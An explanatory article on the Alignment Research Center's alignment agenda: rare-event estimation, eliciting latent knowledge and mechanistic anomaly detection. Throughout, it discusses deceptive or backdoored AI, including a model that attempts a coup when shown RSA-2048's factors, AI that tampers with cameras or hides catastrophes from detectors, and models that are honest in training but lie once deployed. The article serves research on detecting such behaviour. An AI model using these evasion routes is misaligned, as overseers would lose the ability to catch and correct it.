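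Even a perfect estimate might not help with an example that Christiano proposed. A model behaves well until someone shows it the prime factors of RSA-2048, a particular 617-digit number, and then it attempts a coup. The model can check the factors by multiplying them. An attacker who doesn't know them has to guess, with roughly a $10^{-308}$ chance of success, so the estimated risk is too small to affect training. ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need a more sophisticated method, but according to Matolcsi it had not proposed one. An explanation of the model would presumably include the multiplication and the comparison with RSA-2048, but ARC would need a way to penalise this mechanism regardless of how likely it was to activate.

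Matolcsi worries most that good estimates may be impossible. One example is the probability that a chatbot, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words that end in a death threat. A huge number of unlikely stories could lead to that ending. If the chatbot can search the web as it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

### Fooling the detector

Let $q$ be the probability that a model causes a catastrophe, and $c$ the probability that the detector notices when it does. Ignoring false alarms, the estimator measures their product,

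$$P(\text{detected catastrophe}) = qc.$$

Training can lower this number by making the model safer, which reduces $q$, or by making it better at hiding catastrophes, which reduces $c$.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that even a skilled deceiver would get caught one time in a trillion. If a model causes a catastrophe on one input in 1,000 ($q$) and the detector notices one in a trillion of these ($c$), the probability of a detected catastrophe, $qc$, is $10^{-15}$. Sampling would almost never find an event this rare, but a good estimator might. If developers also knew that $c$ could never fall below one in a trillion, then training the model until the estimate of $qc$ fell to $10^{-20}$ would guarantee that $q$ was at most $10^{-8}$. Without a known minimum for $c$, a lower estimate could mean that the model had become better at hiding catastrophes. ARC concedes that it doesn't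 know how to build a detector with a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe.

Christiano suggests asking the estimator what a thorough investigation would find if people shut down all the AI systems at the most incriminating moment. He thinks reliable answers to questions like this would achieve most of what ARC wants. But he calls the approach "far from bulletproof", because a model might leave nothing for investigators to find.

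### The diamond and the cameras

Deceiving an observer doesn't require a very advanced AI. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's approach, describes a robot arm that was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. A second camera would have exposed this trick, but a sufficiently capable system might find a way to fool both.

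ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge makes the same point with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI controls the vault's defences and chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. The chosen plan might protect the diamond or put a picture of it in front of the camera. If the AI correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show, something inside the AI must reflect the tampering, and the problem is to get the AI to report it.

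An obvious approach is to add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers train it on simple cases where people know the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the AI has worked out into human terms, while the other predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, and developers can't include those cases in the training data because they don't know the right answers.

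Mistakes in the data make this worse. If people mislabel 1% of the training videos, the honest reporter's answers on those videos are marked wrong. The reporter that imitates people reproduces their mistakes and gets a perfect score, so training favours it.

### Good results for the usual reason

ARC's proposed solution is mechanistic anomaly detection. Mark Xu, who wrote the 2021 report with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, introduces ordinary anomaly detection on the podcast AXRP (2023) with the example of a widget factory. The owner can't define a bad widget but knows that the average one is good, and so looks for unusual ones.

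Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this to the way a network produces an output, rather than to the input or the output itself. Developers start with cases in which they are sure nobody tampered with the cameras. They find an explanation for why the AI predicts a diamond in those cases, for example that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the picture looks the same, but the usual explanation no longer applies because the atoms have changed.

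In the simplest case, the network's score for "a diamond is visible" might be $d + t$, where $d$ comes from its representation of the diamond and $t$ from its representation of a picture in front of the camera. In the trusted cases $t$ is always 0, so the explanation involves only $d$. If a new input has $d = 0$ and $t = 1$, the score is 1 as usual, but it comes entirely from $t$, which the explanation does not cover. A real network would not separate the two so neatly, so ARC needs a general theory of explanation.

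The same method might catch a model that answers honestly during training in order to survive but lies once deployed. Its answers during training vary because its beliefs vary, while its strategy of being honest stays the same, but after deployment changes in that strategy also affect its answers. Developers who noticed the difference could shut the model down and retrain it, unless the first lie had already caused a disaster.

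In late 2022, about a third of ARC's research went into detecting anomalies using explanations, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). By June 2026 the work was mostly on hold. Winer writes that a working method would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high score in unintended ways), but that "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work". He doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. *MAD Agenda*, by a researcher outside ARC, proposes some mathematical conjectures that could make the problem more precise, but its author was still defining the problems.

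### Harmless anomalies and dangerous habits

Matolcsi objects that a good reason can differ from the usual one. Suppose a robber uses a swarm of tiny robots to lift the diamond, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never came up in training. ARC agrees that a detector based only on trusted examples would raise a false alarm here. Matolcsi fears that even an unfamiliar type of drill could trigger one, while others at ARC expected false alarms only in much stranger situations.

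False alarms can make a detector useless even if they are uncommon. If the AI tampers with the cameras on one input in a million, and the detector flags one harmless input in 1,000, developers will get about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

ARC has considered a setting where an anomaly is clearly defined. Developers trust a slow model and train a fast one to give the same answers. An anomaly is any case where the two would disagree, and the task is to detect it without running the slow model. Matolcsi sees no way to do this when the two models work differently. For example, a fast chess program may often choose the same move as a search through every possible continuation, but nothing in the fast program has to correspond to the steps of the search.

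Another of ARC's ideas is to detect tampering by removing part of an AI's plan and checking whether the cameras then contradict each other. If an AI has tampered with two cameras and we remove one of these actions, one camera shows a diamond and the other an empty vault. If an honest AI has locked the door and we remove that action, a thief may take the diamond, but both cameras will show an empty vault. The test fails when a robber attacks the cameras and an honest AI defends them, because removing half of the AI's defence also produces a contradiction. ARC had no solution. Matolcsi supports experiments that disrupt a model's plans or activations to expose deception, but doubts that they need ARC's theory of explanation.

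A model could also betray its developers in use for the same reason it behaved well in training, if it always does whatever will gain it the most power later. Whether a detector would flag the betrayal depends on how detailed the explanation of the training behaviour is. The explanation "it did what served its goal" would still hold during the betrayal, so the detector would flag it only if it used a more detailed explanation, such as "it told the truth because that was its policy". Christiano's hope depends on the more detailed kind. But a more detailed explanation would also fail to cover more harmless behaviour, so answering this objection makes the problem of false alarms worse. Matolcsi adds that a scheming model might already have done small amounts of hidden damage during training, in which case the trusted examples would not be clean.

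### What to align to

Winer says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the choice of what to align an AI to. People have never managed to capture morality in a short list of precise rules. He says the best current plans combine deferring to what users will want later and to the model's guess about what an idealised version of them would want. He finds a fairly modest version most plausible, in which the AI keeps users safe and helps them learn about the world according to their present preferences, and leaves hard questions to their future selves.

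Even this is technically difficult, because an AI that tries to earn its user's later approval could either do something the user will be glad of or change the user so that almost anything would seem good. Winer considers telling these apart a real technical problem, and thinks anomaly detection might help. He suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could be used to train a model towards either of his two kinds of deference, but he doesn't expect anyone to be able to test this for years.

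One reader of *Returning to ARC* argued that explaining a model's weights can't show whether it is aligned, because alignment is a relation between the model, the people it serves and their situation. An employee who ignores an instruction, for example, could be disobeying or using good judgement, depending on what the manager was trying to achieve, and a complete account of the employee's brain would not show which. This seems right about alignment in general, but it matters less for preventing disasters. The same reader accepts that explanations could provide strong assurance that a model followed specific rules, such as not accessing certain data.

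In a comment, someone asked what would ensure that even a precisely specified goal keeps its intended meaning when ARC turns it into a loss function. Christiano answered that ARC is working first on computations, where every question has an exact meaning, and will then move on to things that people can easily observe and define. For a concept such as "diamond", which has no good definition, he hopes to refer to whatever causes a certain pattern in the observations, though he says this is far from a complete account.

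### If the plan fails

In reply to Matolcsi, one ARC researcher defended the agenda without relying on this plan. The researcher personally thinks the best reason to do the work is that it could produce a formal theory of explanation that convincingly applies to neural networks. Such a theory would probably be useful for something, as would a complete understanding of a network gained by other means. Rare-event estimation and anomaly detection would then be tests of the theory, and ARC could replace them with other tests.

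Matolcsi asked for an example of a use that doesn't require ARC to deal with real data. Matolcsi and some colleagues could think of only one, estimating how often a formally defined catastrophe occurs on formally defined inputs, and they did not find it compelling.

The claim is more convincing for some failures than for others. If anomaly detection never works and nobody agrees on what to align to, developers with a good estimator could still estimate how often a coding agent would switch off its monitor, because a simple program can recognise that event without a theory of human values. But if ARC can't handle real inputs, its theory might only predict a chess program's results with less computation than playing the games, which would do little to make language models safer. And if nobody can find explanations for trained networks, developers won't be able to apply the theory to them.

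Matolcsi is far more pessimistic about the full plan, but thinks there is a decent chance that the work will produce a useful practical technique along the way, as interpretability research produced sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders have done worse than simple methods on several practical tasks, so a comparable technique would be a modest result for such an ambitious agenda.
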